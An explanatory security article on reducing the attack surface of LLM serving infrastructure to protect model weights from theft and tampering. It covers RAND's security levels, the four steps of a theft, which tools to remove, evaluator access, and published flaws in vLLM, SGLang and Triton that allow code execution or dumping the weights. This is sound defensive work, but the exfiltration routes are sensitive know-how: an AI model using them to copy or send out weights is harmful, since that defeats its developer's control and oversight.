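# Reducing the attack surface of model-serving infrastructure to protect model weights

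## Where the weights sit during serving, and who might attack them

A large language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that turn a user's text into an answer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without involving its owner.

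To serve users, a model's weights must sit decrypted on running machines, so they cannot be kept on a disconnected disk in a vault. Those machines also run an operating system, drivers, administration tools and many other programs, any of which may give an attacker a way in or a way to take the weights out. Operators reduce this attack surface by removing programs, closing interfaces, isolating the weights and limiting what can leave, as far as serving the model allows. Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND.

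### The path of a request

The serving stack is all the hardware and software between a user's request and the model's answer. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides an AI data centre into four zones: external access, computing, data storage and management. A request passes through the access and computing zones. It arrives from the internet at a public interface and reaches an AI gateway, which checks the sender's credentials, counts the tokens (words or parts of words) each customer uses, enforces rate limits, filters content and forwards the request to a suitable server.

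Next a scheduler batches the request with others and assigns it to accelerators, the graphics processors or similar chips that do the arithmetic. The inference engine, a program such as vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, has already loaded the weights onto these chips. It runs the text through the model to produce the answer token by token. For each new token, the chips typically read the weights again from their own high-speed memory, along with a cache of results from earlier in the conversation. The tokens travel back the same way, and the operator may filter and log them before the user sees them.

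Only the computing stage needs the weights. The gateway handles text, so an intruder who gets no further can read conversations and misuse the model but finds no weights there to copy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly separates a chat server from an inference server, and assumes that the attacker fully controls the inference server. (Exfiltration means moving stolen data out of the owner's systems.) In practice, the two stages can overlap. Guo and Tomlinson note that a gateway may also run inside the computing zone, e.g., to serve AI agents.

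### Where the weights lie, and in what form

The master copy of the weights is kept in storage, often a cloud provider's. Encryption is standard advice, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends it for weights both at rest and in transit. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, storage holds only the encrypted file, and a separate key management service gives access to the key under a written policy. The two companies warn that an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account may be able to decrypt the weights simply by editing that policy.

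Servers commonly keep another copy on a local disk, so that the engine can restart without fetching terabytes over the network. Disk encryption protects the weights if someone steals the drive, but it does little against a program on the running server, because the operating system decrypts the file for any program with permission to read it.

The server typically reads the weights file into its ordinary memory when the engine starts, then passes the weights to the accelerators. In a conventional set-up, the weights are unencrypted from this point on. A hardware enclave, which is an area of memory and computation that the host's operating system and staff can't access, can keep the host's memory encrypted. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, can also receive encrypted weights and decrypt them internally. Without that feature, the weights travel from the processor to the accelerator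 unencrypted, even if the host has an enclave.

In all of these designs, the weights sit unencrypted in accelerator memory, because the chips need their actual values to multiply them by the user's numbers. Methods of computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The H100 therefore leaves the weights in its memory unencrypted and protects them by blocking other programs' access to that memory.

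The links between machines are harder to assess. A frontier model, one at or beyond the best of its time, generally does not fit on one accelerator, so the engine gives each chip a slice of the weights. The chips exchange intermediate results over fast connections such as NVLink within a rack and InfiniBand between racks. The weights cross these links less often, mainly when an operator copies them from one running machine to another or distributes a new version. Many of the links also allow remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write memory that another has opened to it without going through the other's operating system. Whether the traffic is encrypted depends on the product and its settings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave this question out of scope. Their design treats the accelerator as a single device attached to its host, so it does not answer the question for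 a model spread over many chips.

Some copies of the weights, such as backups, are stored outside the serving stack, so hardening the servers does not protect them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to scale this back.

### What else reaches these machines

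The developer's engineers can reach the weights, as can the cloud provider's staff if the hardware is rented. Most of them work through the control plane, the administrative interfaces for starting, configuring, updating and monitoring servers. An administrator can use it to shut down a service, duplicate it or rewrite its security policy, often without logging in to the machine that holds the weights.

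Attackers can also get in below the operating system, through a server's baseboard management controller. This small, separate processor on the motherboard lets administrators restart and troubleshoot the machine remotely. It can change start-up settings and install firmware (the software that runs before and beneath the operating system). Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant for AI data centres, because malicious code at this level can survive a complete reinstallation.

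Monitoring agents are programs that run on each server and report on its health or suspicious activity, and they often need broad rights to do so. Deployment pipelines build the software and push it to the servers. Anyone who can alter a build can place code where the weights are decrypted, which is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target".

RAND names five environments in which weights need protection: training, research such as fine-tuning, internal use, the public interface, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. If a developer runs several of these on one cluster, research tools such as debuggers, notebooks and evaluation harnesses end up close to the weights that serve the public. An evaluation harness, which runs a model through tests and scores it, often executes code that the model has written. Operators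 usually confine such code to a sandbox, an isolated workspace, but a flaw in the isolation can let it reach the host or neighbouring memory. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors.

### Why serving is more exposed than storage

RAND recommends keeping weights on a network with no connection to the outside world for its highest level of protection, but makes an exception for production use, since a model that customers call over the internet has to stay reachable. In 2024, RAND had no finished answer for that case and asked for more research and development.

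A storage system can refuse connections from all but a few known machines, but a serving system has to accept text, images or files from anyone with an account. Some of the software that processes these inputs runs where the weights are, so any user could try to exploit a flaw in it to reach them. Weights exposed this way are ready for use, whereas a thief who copies an encrypted file from storage still has to find the key.

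Serving a model at scale makes its weights more exposed. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights in accelerator memory, points out that inference is spread over rented accelerators, shared data centres and many locations, while the weights stay the same across millions of requests. An attacker therefore needs to breach only the weakest site, and even a slow theft can yield a current model. Heavy traffic may also help hide the theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* says the attacker's main advantage is that users expect to make an extremely large number of calls a day.

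According to the same paper, the defender has an advantage because the weights are large and because what a model computes and sends out is largely predictable. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) likewise assumes that an intruder has already reached unencrypted weights on an inference server but, lacking physical access, must still send them out over the network. A defender can therefore obstruct an attacker at two separate steps, reaching the weights and removing them.

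### Attack surface, trusted computing base, least functionality

The **attack surface** of a system is the set of points at which an attacker can send data to it, run code in it or take data out. RAND gives the Chromebook as an example of a system with a limited attack surface. This laptop is built around a web browser and has far fewer points of entry than a general-purpose computer with dozens of installed programs.

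The **trusted computing base** is the set of components that must all behave correctly for a security promise to hold. For example, a password manager is meant to keep passwords secret. The base for this promise includes the program itself and the operating system, since either could read the passwords once the user unlocks them. It need not include the online service that stores the encrypted backup, because that service never receives the key. In model serving, the size of the base is partly a design choice. If an operator treats an entire virtual machine as the enclave, the base includes that machine's operating system and services, most of which a leaner enclave would leave out.

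**Least functionality** is the rule that a system should contain and permit only what its task needs. A railway ticket machine may run on an ordinary operating system, but it does not need an e-mail program or games, so a careful operator removes them. The rule differs from least privilege, which limits what each user or program may do with the functions that remain.

### Theft and tampering

Stealing weights means copying them, which spares the thief the cost of training. According to figures RAND collected, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. To run the copy, the thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief can then use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring,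 and the owner cannot recall the copy.

Tampering means unauthorised change to the weights or to the software that runs them. The attacker doesn't gain a copy of the model but can influence the one that others rely on, e.g., by making its answers worse or changing its behaviour in chosen situations. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers substantially lowered a model's accuracy by inducing memory errors in graphics processors. The size of the weights helps protect them against theft but gives little protection against tampering, since a harmful change may be very small. However, an owner who notices the change and has a clean copy can restore the original.

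Tampering and theft can also be steps in one operation, because altered serving software can send out the weights it was supposed to protect. But RAND's report covers only theft, copying and mimicry, and treats integrity as important but out of scope, so its security levels give little direct information about resistance to tampering. In mimicry, an attacker uses the public interface as any customer would and trains an imitation on the model's answers, so removing tools from the server does not prevent it.

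### The attackers and the security levels

RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by their people, time, money and starting position. The sums of money in these definitions are upper limits for a single operation. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprinted the classes unchanged.

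| Class and matching level | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 / SL2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 / SL3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources but significant access |
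| OC4 / SL4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources |
| OC5 / SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, or most of that class, but for SL5 it requires only that the claim be plausible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a posture that "could plausibly thwart" operations at that level. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. It drew up lists of measures for each level in consultation with experts, and describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

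Attackers' budgets and headcounts are also a rough guide to their ability, and that guide may become outdated. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If so, an operation with the money and staff of OC2 could perform like one from a higher class, and a defence designed for an attacker with OC2's budget would be too weak.

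### How shrinking the surface differs from other defences

Suppose a serving machine has a debugger, which engineers use to inspect a running program and its memory. Patching fixes the debugger's known flaws, but the patched version can still read memory. Detection raises an alarm when someone attaches the debugger to the inference engine, but a person or program must then respond in time. Staff vetting reduces the chance that an engineer with access to the machine will misuse the debugger. Removing the debugger eliminates its ability to read memory and any undiscovered flaws, so an intruder would have to bring a substitute.

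RAND lists restricted interfaces, software updates, monitoring and personnel security as separate measures, and warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. A stripped-down server still needs patches for its remaining programs, and it does not protect against an authorised administrator who copies the weights through an interface needed for the job.

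## The reasoning for removing tools and interfaces, and where it stops

Removing a program from a serving machine lowers the risk of theft only if an intruder would have used it. To find out, an operator can go through each step of an imagined theft and ask whether the program would have helped.

### The four steps of a theft

A thief who starts outside the operator's systems normally has to do four things:

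1. Get in. The attacker gains a first foothold in the serving stack, e.g. through a flaw in a program that reads users' requests, an administrative page without a password or an engineer's stolen login.
2. Spread. The first machine often holds no weights, so the attacker searches it for passwords and keys, acquires more rights and moves on to a machine that does hold them.
3. Read the weights. An operating system normally stops one program from reading another's memory, and file permissions protect the copy on disk. The attacker needs a tool or a privilege that gets around these barriers.
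4. Get them out. The attacker sends a file of up to several terabytes past whatever watches or limits outgoing traffic.

Blocking any one step completely would prevent the theft. Most measures only lower the odds at one step, which is why operators combine them.

An attack can skip steps if a flaw in the inference engine gives an outsider direct access to the weights, or if the attacker is an engineer who already has a valid login. Tampering starts with the same two steps as theft, getting in and spreading, so removing tools that help an intruder do either also protects against tampering. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave, does little to prevent it.

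### What to remove, and what takes its place

The table applies the four steps to the components that an operator can most easily remove from a serving machine. An "image" is a complete, fixed copy of the software for a machine or container.

| Component | What an intruder gains | Steps it helps | What replaces it in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and package managers | A way to build attack programs on the spot or download them | Spread, get out | A separate build machine that produces a finished, signed image; updates replace the whole image |
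| Debuggers and memory dumps | The contents of another program's memory | Read | Logs and error codes; engineers reproduce the fault on a test machine with a dummy model |
| Profilers | Detailed records of the engine's work, written to large files | Read, get out | A few fixed timing counters; detailed profiling on a test machine |
| Shells and notebooks | A convenient place to run commands; a notebook server also accepts code over the network | Get in, spread | Automated deployment; emergency access that needs approval, expires and leaves a record |
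| Evaluation harnesses | A program whose job includes running unreviewed code | Get in, spread | A harness on other machines that sends prompts through the customer interface |
| Administrative endpoints | Direct commands to the engine, sometimes without a login | Get in, read | Settings fixed at start-up; a separate management network; a list of permitted routes |
| Monitoring agents | Broad rights and a standing outgoing connection | Spread, get out | A small exporter that sends fixed measurements; observation from outside the machine |

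Compilers and package managers are the easiest tools to remove, because finished software rarely needs them. *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes how a server at the security company Synacktiv stopped building its inference engine locally. The first version had a compiler and other build tools, and built llama.cpp, a compact inference engine, from source. The final version ran the engine from a prebuilt image in a container, which isolates a program and its libraries but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. The host still installed a package that compiles Nvidia's driver locally, whereas a stricter operator would build the driver elsewhere too.

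Memory dumps are easier to overlook than debuggers. When a program crashes, the operating system may save its memory to a file so that engineers can find the fault. If an inference engine crashes while loading a model, that file can contain weights. It may stay on the disk with looser permissions than the original weight files, or be sent automatically to a fault-reporting service. Operators can switch dumps off without removing any program, but this makes faults harder to find.

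Administrative endpoints are addresses on a server that accept commands or return internal information. vLLM's documentation lists several for development and debugging that "should never be enabled in production". Some reset the engine's caches or put the engine to sleep, which interrupts the service. Another, which the developers mark as extremely dangerous, lets the caller run arbitrary internal functions of the engine. These endpoints are available only if the operator turns on a development setting, and the profiler's endpoints only if profiling is on. But their code stays in the software, so an intruder who can restart the engine with different settings could turn them on.

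Requiring callers to present an API key protects only the vLLM endpoints whose paths begin with certain prefixes, and vLLM's developers warn that many other sensitive endpoints on the same server require no authentication. They advise operators to block all incoming connections except those to the public interface's port, and to let only trusted hosts reach the ports that machines use to communicate with each other.

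Senges put a small web server in front of the engine. It forwarded eleven combinations of address and request type and refused everything else, including a route that had formerly revealed users' prompts. The engine listened on a local socket file, so its container needed no network connection. Without one, an intruder in the container would have had to send data out through the web server's replies. Senges also denied the container the privilege of tracing other processes, which debuggers use to read memory.

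This is one engineer's account of a design, and nobody attacked the resulting system. He was protecting the company's prompts rather than the model's weights, which were public. The measures also apply to secret weights because prompts and weights pass through the same process and could leave by the same routes.

Monitoring agents are the hardest entry in the table to judge. An agent with administrator rights and a permanent connection to a central server is a useful target for an attacker, and whoever controls the server may control every agent. But without an agent, an intruder may go unnoticed for months. A workable compromise is to measure network traffic and power use from outside the machine and leave inside it only a small program that reports a fixed set of numbers and accepts no commands. This loses some detail, such as which program opened which file.

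### Measuring the surface

Defenders need to decide which removals to make first. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing two versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack instead of known bugs, so that the count also covers places where nobody has found a bug yet. They described the attack surface along three dimensions: targets and enablers, channels and protocols, and access rights. An enabler is a resource that an attacker uses to reach the actual target.

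Wing later refined the measure with Pratyusa Manadhata. Their version considers only the resources through which data can enter or leave the system, and sorts them into methods (pieces of code that receive or send data), channels (such as network ports) and data items (such as files that an outsider can influence). Each resource gets a ratio, *d/e*, in which *d* is the damage an attacker could do with it and *e* is the effort needed to reach it. The measurement is a set of three sums:

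attack surface = ( Σ *d/e* over methods, Σ *d/e* over channels, Σ *d/e* over data items )

In practice, the privileges a method runs with serve as the estimate of damage, and the access rights an attacker needs beforehand as the estimate of effort. Suppose, with invented scores, that a profiling endpoint runs with administrator rights (*d* = 5) and anyone can call it (*e* = 1). It adds 5 to the sum for methods. Putting the endpoint behind a staff login (*e* = 5) reduces its contribution to 1, and removing it reduces the contribution to 0. A harmless health check that runs with few rights and is open to all (*d* = 1, *e* = 1) scores 1, the same as the profiler behind its login.

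As a way of comparing two configurations of one server, this is sensible. But the metric has several gaps when the concern is stolen weights:

- It gives carefully tested code and careless code the same score if they run with the same privileges and require the same access.
- It adds resources up, whereas a theft is a chain. Closing nine of ten equal routes cuts the sum by 90%, yet a capable attacker may need only the tenth.
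- Administrator rights on a gateway that holds no weights count as much as the same rights on an inference server.
- A compiler that takes no data from outside scores nothing, although it may help an intruder to spread. The older category of enablers had a place for such tools.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the chain. A serving system has three independent ways in, and within a year an attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding through the first and a 5% chance through each of the other two. An attacker who gets in has a 50% chance of spreading to the weights and reading them, and an attacker who reads them has a 40% chance of getting them out.

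The chance that all three ways in hold for a year is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 88.4%. So the chance that at least one fails is 11.6%, and the yearly risk of theft is 11.6% × 50% × 40%, or about 2.3%. The operator then considers several changes, each made on its own:

| Change | Get in | Reach and read | Get out | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 50% | 40% | 2.3% |
| Close both 5% routes | 2% | 50% | 40% | 0.4% |
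| Delete 300 unreachable packages | 11.6% | 50% | 40% | 2.3% |
| Remove tools that help an intruder spread and read | 11.6% | 40% | 40% | 1.8% |
| Limit outgoing data | 11.6% | 50% | 20% | 1.2% |

Deleting the 300 packages changes nothing because they are "unreachable", which here means that no outsider can trigger them and no intruder could use them. This condition is strict because an intruder who can run commands can start almost any program on the machine, so a package that no customer request touches may still help with later steps of the attack. The number of deleted packages is therefore of little use as a measure of security until someone has checked how an attacker could have used them, both before and after a break-in.

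The result also holds only if the three ways in are independent. If both 5% routes rely on the same engineer's password and always fail together, the starting risk is about 1.4%, and closing only one of them doesn't lower it, since the stolen password still opens the other. Attackers may also adapt. If they concentrate on the remaining route after the other two are closed, and raise its odds from 2% to 6%, the risk is 1.2%, three times the 0.4% in the table.

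Operators will rarely know these odds with confidence. The comparison still helps them decide what to do first, because closing a reachable route reduces risk more than deleting an unreachable package, whatever the exact figures.

### Code that is already next to the weights

A debugger helps an attacker get from one program into another. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the inference engine doesn't need that help, because the injected code already runs inside the program that loaded the weights. The code has the engine's access to the accelerator and its permission to read the model file. Removing debugging tools from the server therefore does little to stop this attacker from reading the weights.

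Code attached to the serving software can copy data from a model without a separate debugger. Researchers use vllm-lens, an open-source library from the UK's AI Security Institute, to attach small pieces of Python, called hooks, to vLLM. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how these hooks copy out the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes at each layer. Hostile code in the same position could copy the weights.

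Python also makes removal less effective. Many engines run on it, and a Python interpreter can open files, make network connections, compress data and start other programs, so an attacker has little need for the shell or file-transfer program that the operator deleted. A rule against launching unapproved programs doesn't help much either, because the interpreter is approved and the attacker's script runs inside it.

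An operator could choose an engine written in a compiled language, as Senges did with llama.cpp, which is mainly in C++. This removes the interpreter, but programming errors in C++ can let an attacker overwrite memory. The operator could also split the engine, so that a separate process without access to the weights decodes images, checks the form of requests, and passes only simple, fixed-format data to the process that runs the model. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the decoder then gains a foothold in that separate process but not access to the weights. Neither change protects the weights from hostile code that reaches the process running the model, where the operator has to rely on limiting what data can leave.

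### Engines that compile while they run

Accelerators run short programs called kernels (unrelated to the operating system's kernel), and the fastest version of a kernel depends on the chip, the model and the number of requests in a batch. Some engines therefore generate and compile kernels when the model loads or when a new kind of input first arrives. PyTorch, a machine-learning library that many engines rely on, has a compiler for this purpose. These engines use a compiler in production, so removing it may slow them down or stop them from starting.

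The alternative is to compile in advance. The operator runs the engine on a separate build machine with the same type of accelerator, lets it produce all its kernels, and copies the results into the image. The serving machine then loads them without compiling anything. Three things can go wrong with this:

- The compiled kernels may fit only one combination of chip, driver and engine version, so each upgrade needs a new build.
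- A rare input, such as an unusually long one, may call for a kernel that the build never produced. Without a compiler, the engine has to reject the request or fall back on a slower method.
- The build machine, already a valuable target, becomes a better one because it now produces the kernels as well.

Whether a particular engine can run without a compiler depends on its version and settings. An operator can test this by removing the compiler from a trial server and running the full range of real requests. If the compiler has to stay, the operator can restrict it to the engine's account and prevent other programs from starting it. This keeps the compiler from an intruder who came in by another route, but not from an attacker who has compromised the engine.

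The accelerator's driver sets a similar limit. Senges examined the five modules that Nvidia's driver can add to the operating system's kernel and found that he did not need the two for displays and graphics or the one for direct memory transfers between machines. He expected to drop a fourth, which shares memory between the processor and the accelerator, because his model fitted entirely on one chip. But CUDA, Nvidia's standard software for computing on its chips, would not start without it. This module worried him because a single device file gives access to memory management for every accelerator in the machine.

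He avoided the module by switching from CUDA to Vulkan, an open standard for graphics and computing. In his measurements, CUDA processed prompts 2% to 9% faster than Vulkan but generated text at almost the same speed. He still had to share one control device among all the accelerators and trust parts of the driver whose source code he could not inspect.

A frontier developer would find less to remove. Senges served a model of about 60 gigabytes from one chip, while a model spread over many machines may need the direct memory transfers he switched off. His method of blocking a component and seeing whether the workload fails can identify the minimum set of components, but that set differs between installations.

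### Evaluation harnesses and the demand for direct access

An evaluation harness has to run code that nobody has reviewed. This includes programs written by the model, and can include outside code and packages that the test sets bring in. To test the model as an agent, which carries out longer tasks with software tools, the harness may also provide a command line and an internet connection. An attacker's first step in a theft is to get unknown code to run on the operator's machines, and a harness runs such code as part of its normal work. If the weights are on the same machine, only the sandbox separates them from the code.

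Most tests don't require this arrangement. A harness that sends prompts and scores answers can run on a distant network and use the ordinary customer interface, so that only text passes between the harness and the model. But that interface has filters and rate limits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such filters can hide what a model is able to do, and that rate limits can leave evaluators with too few results for sound statistics.

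A separate replica solves that problem. The operator loads the same weights onto machines that serve no customers, turns off the filters and raises the limits, while the harness stays on its own machines. Evaluators can then also test a version without safety training or read the model's full reasoning. Charnock and colleagues class all of this as black-box access, meaning that the evaluator sees the model's inputs and outputs but none of its internal numbers. A replica keeps test software away from the production servers, but it is also one more copy of the weights to steal, so it reduces the overall risk only if the operator protects it as strongly as those servers.

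The objection to this separation is that some dangers are hard to find from outside. Charnock and colleagues argue that prompts can cover only a small part of the possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. They describe two deeper levels of access. Grey-box access lets evaluators see some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, and fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access adds full activations and gradients, which show how changing each internal number would alter the output. Regulation also pushes towards deeper access. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for its signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term.

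In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. The British defence institute RUSI published the paper with support from Google. For theft of the model, they rate reading its internals as high risk, and both ordinary queries and access to the inference infrastructure as medium. They rate infrastructure access as high risk for stolen credentials and for access that continues after the evaluation ends. They based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts, and they call them indicative.

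Charnock and colleagues respond that evaluators can have deep access without holding the weights. A special interface can carry out an evaluator's request on the developer's servers and return only the result, or the evaluators can work on the developer's premises. This answers much of the objection, since an evaluator who needs to see activations does not need a shell on the machine that computes them. But the interface itself can leak information about the model. They also note that token probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model.

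Deep access also conflicts with egress limits. If a model has 100 layers and each outputs 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, returning all of these activations takes 2 megabytes per token, compared with a few bytes for the token's text. Over a million tokens, this comes to 2 terabytes, the size of a model with a trillion two-byte weights. A monitor that allows this much traffic for an evaluation would have trouble detecting a theft of the same size.

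One way around this is to run the analysis where the weights are and release only a summary. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a "verifiable clean room", in which the developer and the auditor agree on a program and run it inside a hardware enclave. The developer's weights and the auditor's test questions both stay private, attestation proves to each side which software ran, and controls on outgoing data restrict what the auditor takes away. Both authors write for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service they used, so their demonstration comes from an interested party.

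The clean room also puts the auditor's program back in the same enclave as the weights, and an enclave does not protect the weights from code running inside it. Security depends on how well the developer has reviewed the agreed program and how narrow the outgoing channel is. A review is manageable for a program that reads activations and reports a score. It is much harder if the program also executes code the model writes in answer to secret questions, because neither side can inspect that code beforehand. Such tests should run on a separate machine even when the rest of the evaluation runs in the enclave.

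Speed is a further reason to keep deep evaluations off production servers. vLLM normally records the operations for each new token and replays them with a single instruction. Hooks written in Python do not run during a replay, so vllm-lens has to turn the recording off. In one set of timings that McCann-Sayles and Verma report, turning it off made the same task take about 3.5 times as long, even without an enclave. Operators would not accept that slowdown for paying customers, so the hooks need their own replica in any case.

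That replica can be temporary. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators have often received a week or less. An operator can build the replica for the evaluation period, issue credentials that expire automatically and delete the machines afterwards. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry and a checklist for ending access. They consider infrastructure access the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

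## Flaws found in model-serving software

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers published dozens of flaws in the programs that load and run models. Many of the serious ones were in features that a production server did not need.

A published flaw normally gets a number in the public CVE catalogue and a severity score from 0 to 10 under a common formula, CVSS. The score depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Flaws that allow remote code execution are among the most serious. They let an outsider send data over a network and have the server run commands hidden in it. On an inference server, those commands may run on the same machine as the unencrypted weights.

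### Unsafe loading of serialised data

To send an object to another program, a program must first serialise it, which means turning it into a string of bytes. Most inference engines use Python, whose built-in serialisation format is pickle. Pickle data consists of instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include calling a function with arguments the sender chooses. Python does not restrict which function, so the sender can run operating-system commands on the receiving machine. The call happens during loading, before the receiving program can check what has arrived. Formats such as JSON and msgpack avoid this because they normally hold only plain values such as numbers, text and lists.

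In 2024, the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, software for running Meta's models, loaded pickle data from network connections without checking who had sent it. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* traces the same mistake through vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code, sometimes whole files, from one project to another. The faulty file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM".

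Meta switched to JSON, Modular switched to msgpack, and vLLM changed its default to a newer engine without the flaw. Nvidia changed TensorRT-LLM to check each message for a cryptographic code that only a sender with the right key can produce. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve had not been fixed.

Some projects kept pickle and tried to restrict what it can call, with poor results. SGLang blocked a list of functions, but CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported in July 2026 that attackers could get around the list because it was incomplete. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24233* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database, records a flaw in TensorRT-LLM's restricted loader for model weights, with a severity score of 8.4. vLLM relied on a PyTorch setting that was supposed to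 limit loading to plain weights. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, the setting did not solve the problem in PyTorch versions before 2.6.0.

Code can also arrive with a model, since public model repositories may contain Python files as well as weights. vLLM lets operators block these files from running, but OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) describes two places in vLLM's code that overrode this setting, a flaw rated 8.8. A developer that serves only its own models is less exposed, unless an intruder has already altered its stored files.

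### Internal ports open to the network

To exploit a pickle flaw, an attacker has to deliver data to the program that loads it. An engine that spreads its work over several processes or machines opens ports so that they can communicate, and its developers often assume that only trusted machines will connect. But if a port listens on all the server's network interfaces, any machine that can reach the server can send data to that port. Oligo, which sells software that detects such attacks, searched the internet for ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved in the ShadowMQ flaws. It found thousands of open connections, but only some clearly belonged to production inference servers.

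Orca Security, another vendor, published three SGLang flaws in March 2026. Two allowed remote code execution and scored 9.8. Both were in optional features, one for generating images and the other for splitting the processing of a request between components, so a default text-only SGLang server had neither flaw. Operators who used the image feature needed a firewall outside SGLang, because the code ignored the setting for the port's address and listened on all network interfaces.

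A CERT/CC researcher drafted a two-part fix. The first part made the image feature's port accept connections only from the same machine, which was enough to prevent remote exploitation. The second replaced pickle with msgpack but fell back on pickle when it could not decode a message as msgpack, so an attacker could still have used pickle. Orca counted more than 20 places where SGLang loads pickle data, and replacing them all would take far longer than restricting a port. CERT/CC later listed SGLang 0.5.10 as the version that fixes all three flaws.

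More flaws of this kind followed. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) describes another image-feature port that listens on every network by default. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes a flaw in an optional backup feature for models whose parts run on different accelerators.

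Closing ports to outsiders does not protect servers in a group from each other. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) notes that an intruder who controls the main machine in a vLLM deployment could use the flaw Oligo reported to take over the others. For another vLLM flaw, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) says the fix is to limit the port to the private network. This stops outsiders, but an intruder already on that network can still connect.

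### Debugging, testing and weight-update endpoints

Some flaws let an attacker take the weights without running any code on the server. Engines can copy weights between running machines, e.g. to install a new version during reinforcement learning. In July 2026, CERT/CC reported that two SGLang endpoints control such transfers, and that if the operator had not set an API key, anyone who could reach these endpoints could make the server send out all its weights. There was no patch at the time. CERT/CC advised operators to restrict network access and disable endpoints they did not use.

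OSV's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) gives this flaw a score of only 7.5, because copying the weights harms confidentiality but not integrity or availability. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) rates its technical impact as "partial". An operator who patches in order of severity would therefore fix this flaw after every flaw that scores 9.8, even though it gives attackers a direct route to the weights. Scores can also depend on who assigns them. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists both 6.3 and 9.3 for the original Llama flaw.

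CERT/CC's July note described five other SGLang flaws, four of them in debugging or administrative functions. Attackers could run code through an endpoint that loads new weights from disk, another that loads small add-ons to a model, and an optional debugging feature called the dumper. If the operator had set only an administrator's key, a status page returned API keys to anyone who requested it.

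The flaws in testing tools were less severe. The third of Orca's flaws, scored 7.8, was in a script that replays saved crash data, and an attacker would have to get an engineer to open a doctored file. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24163* describes a flaw in TensorRT-LLM's functions for testing communication between processes, which only someone with extensive rights on the machine can exploit. Neither flaw gives an outsider a direct way in, but a production server doesn't need either tool.

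In *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, the cloud security company Wiz describes a more complicated attack that combines three flaws it found in Nvidia's Triton server. An oversized request produced an error message containing the name of a private memory area. Triton also has an endpoint where a program can register shared memory to avoid sending large inputs over the network, and this endpoint did not check who owned the memory. An attacker could therefore register the private area, read and change Triton's internal data, and potentially take over the server and steal its models. Wiz did not publish the final steps. Customers on the internet have no use for shared memory on the server, so an operator could have blocked this endpoint with little disruption.

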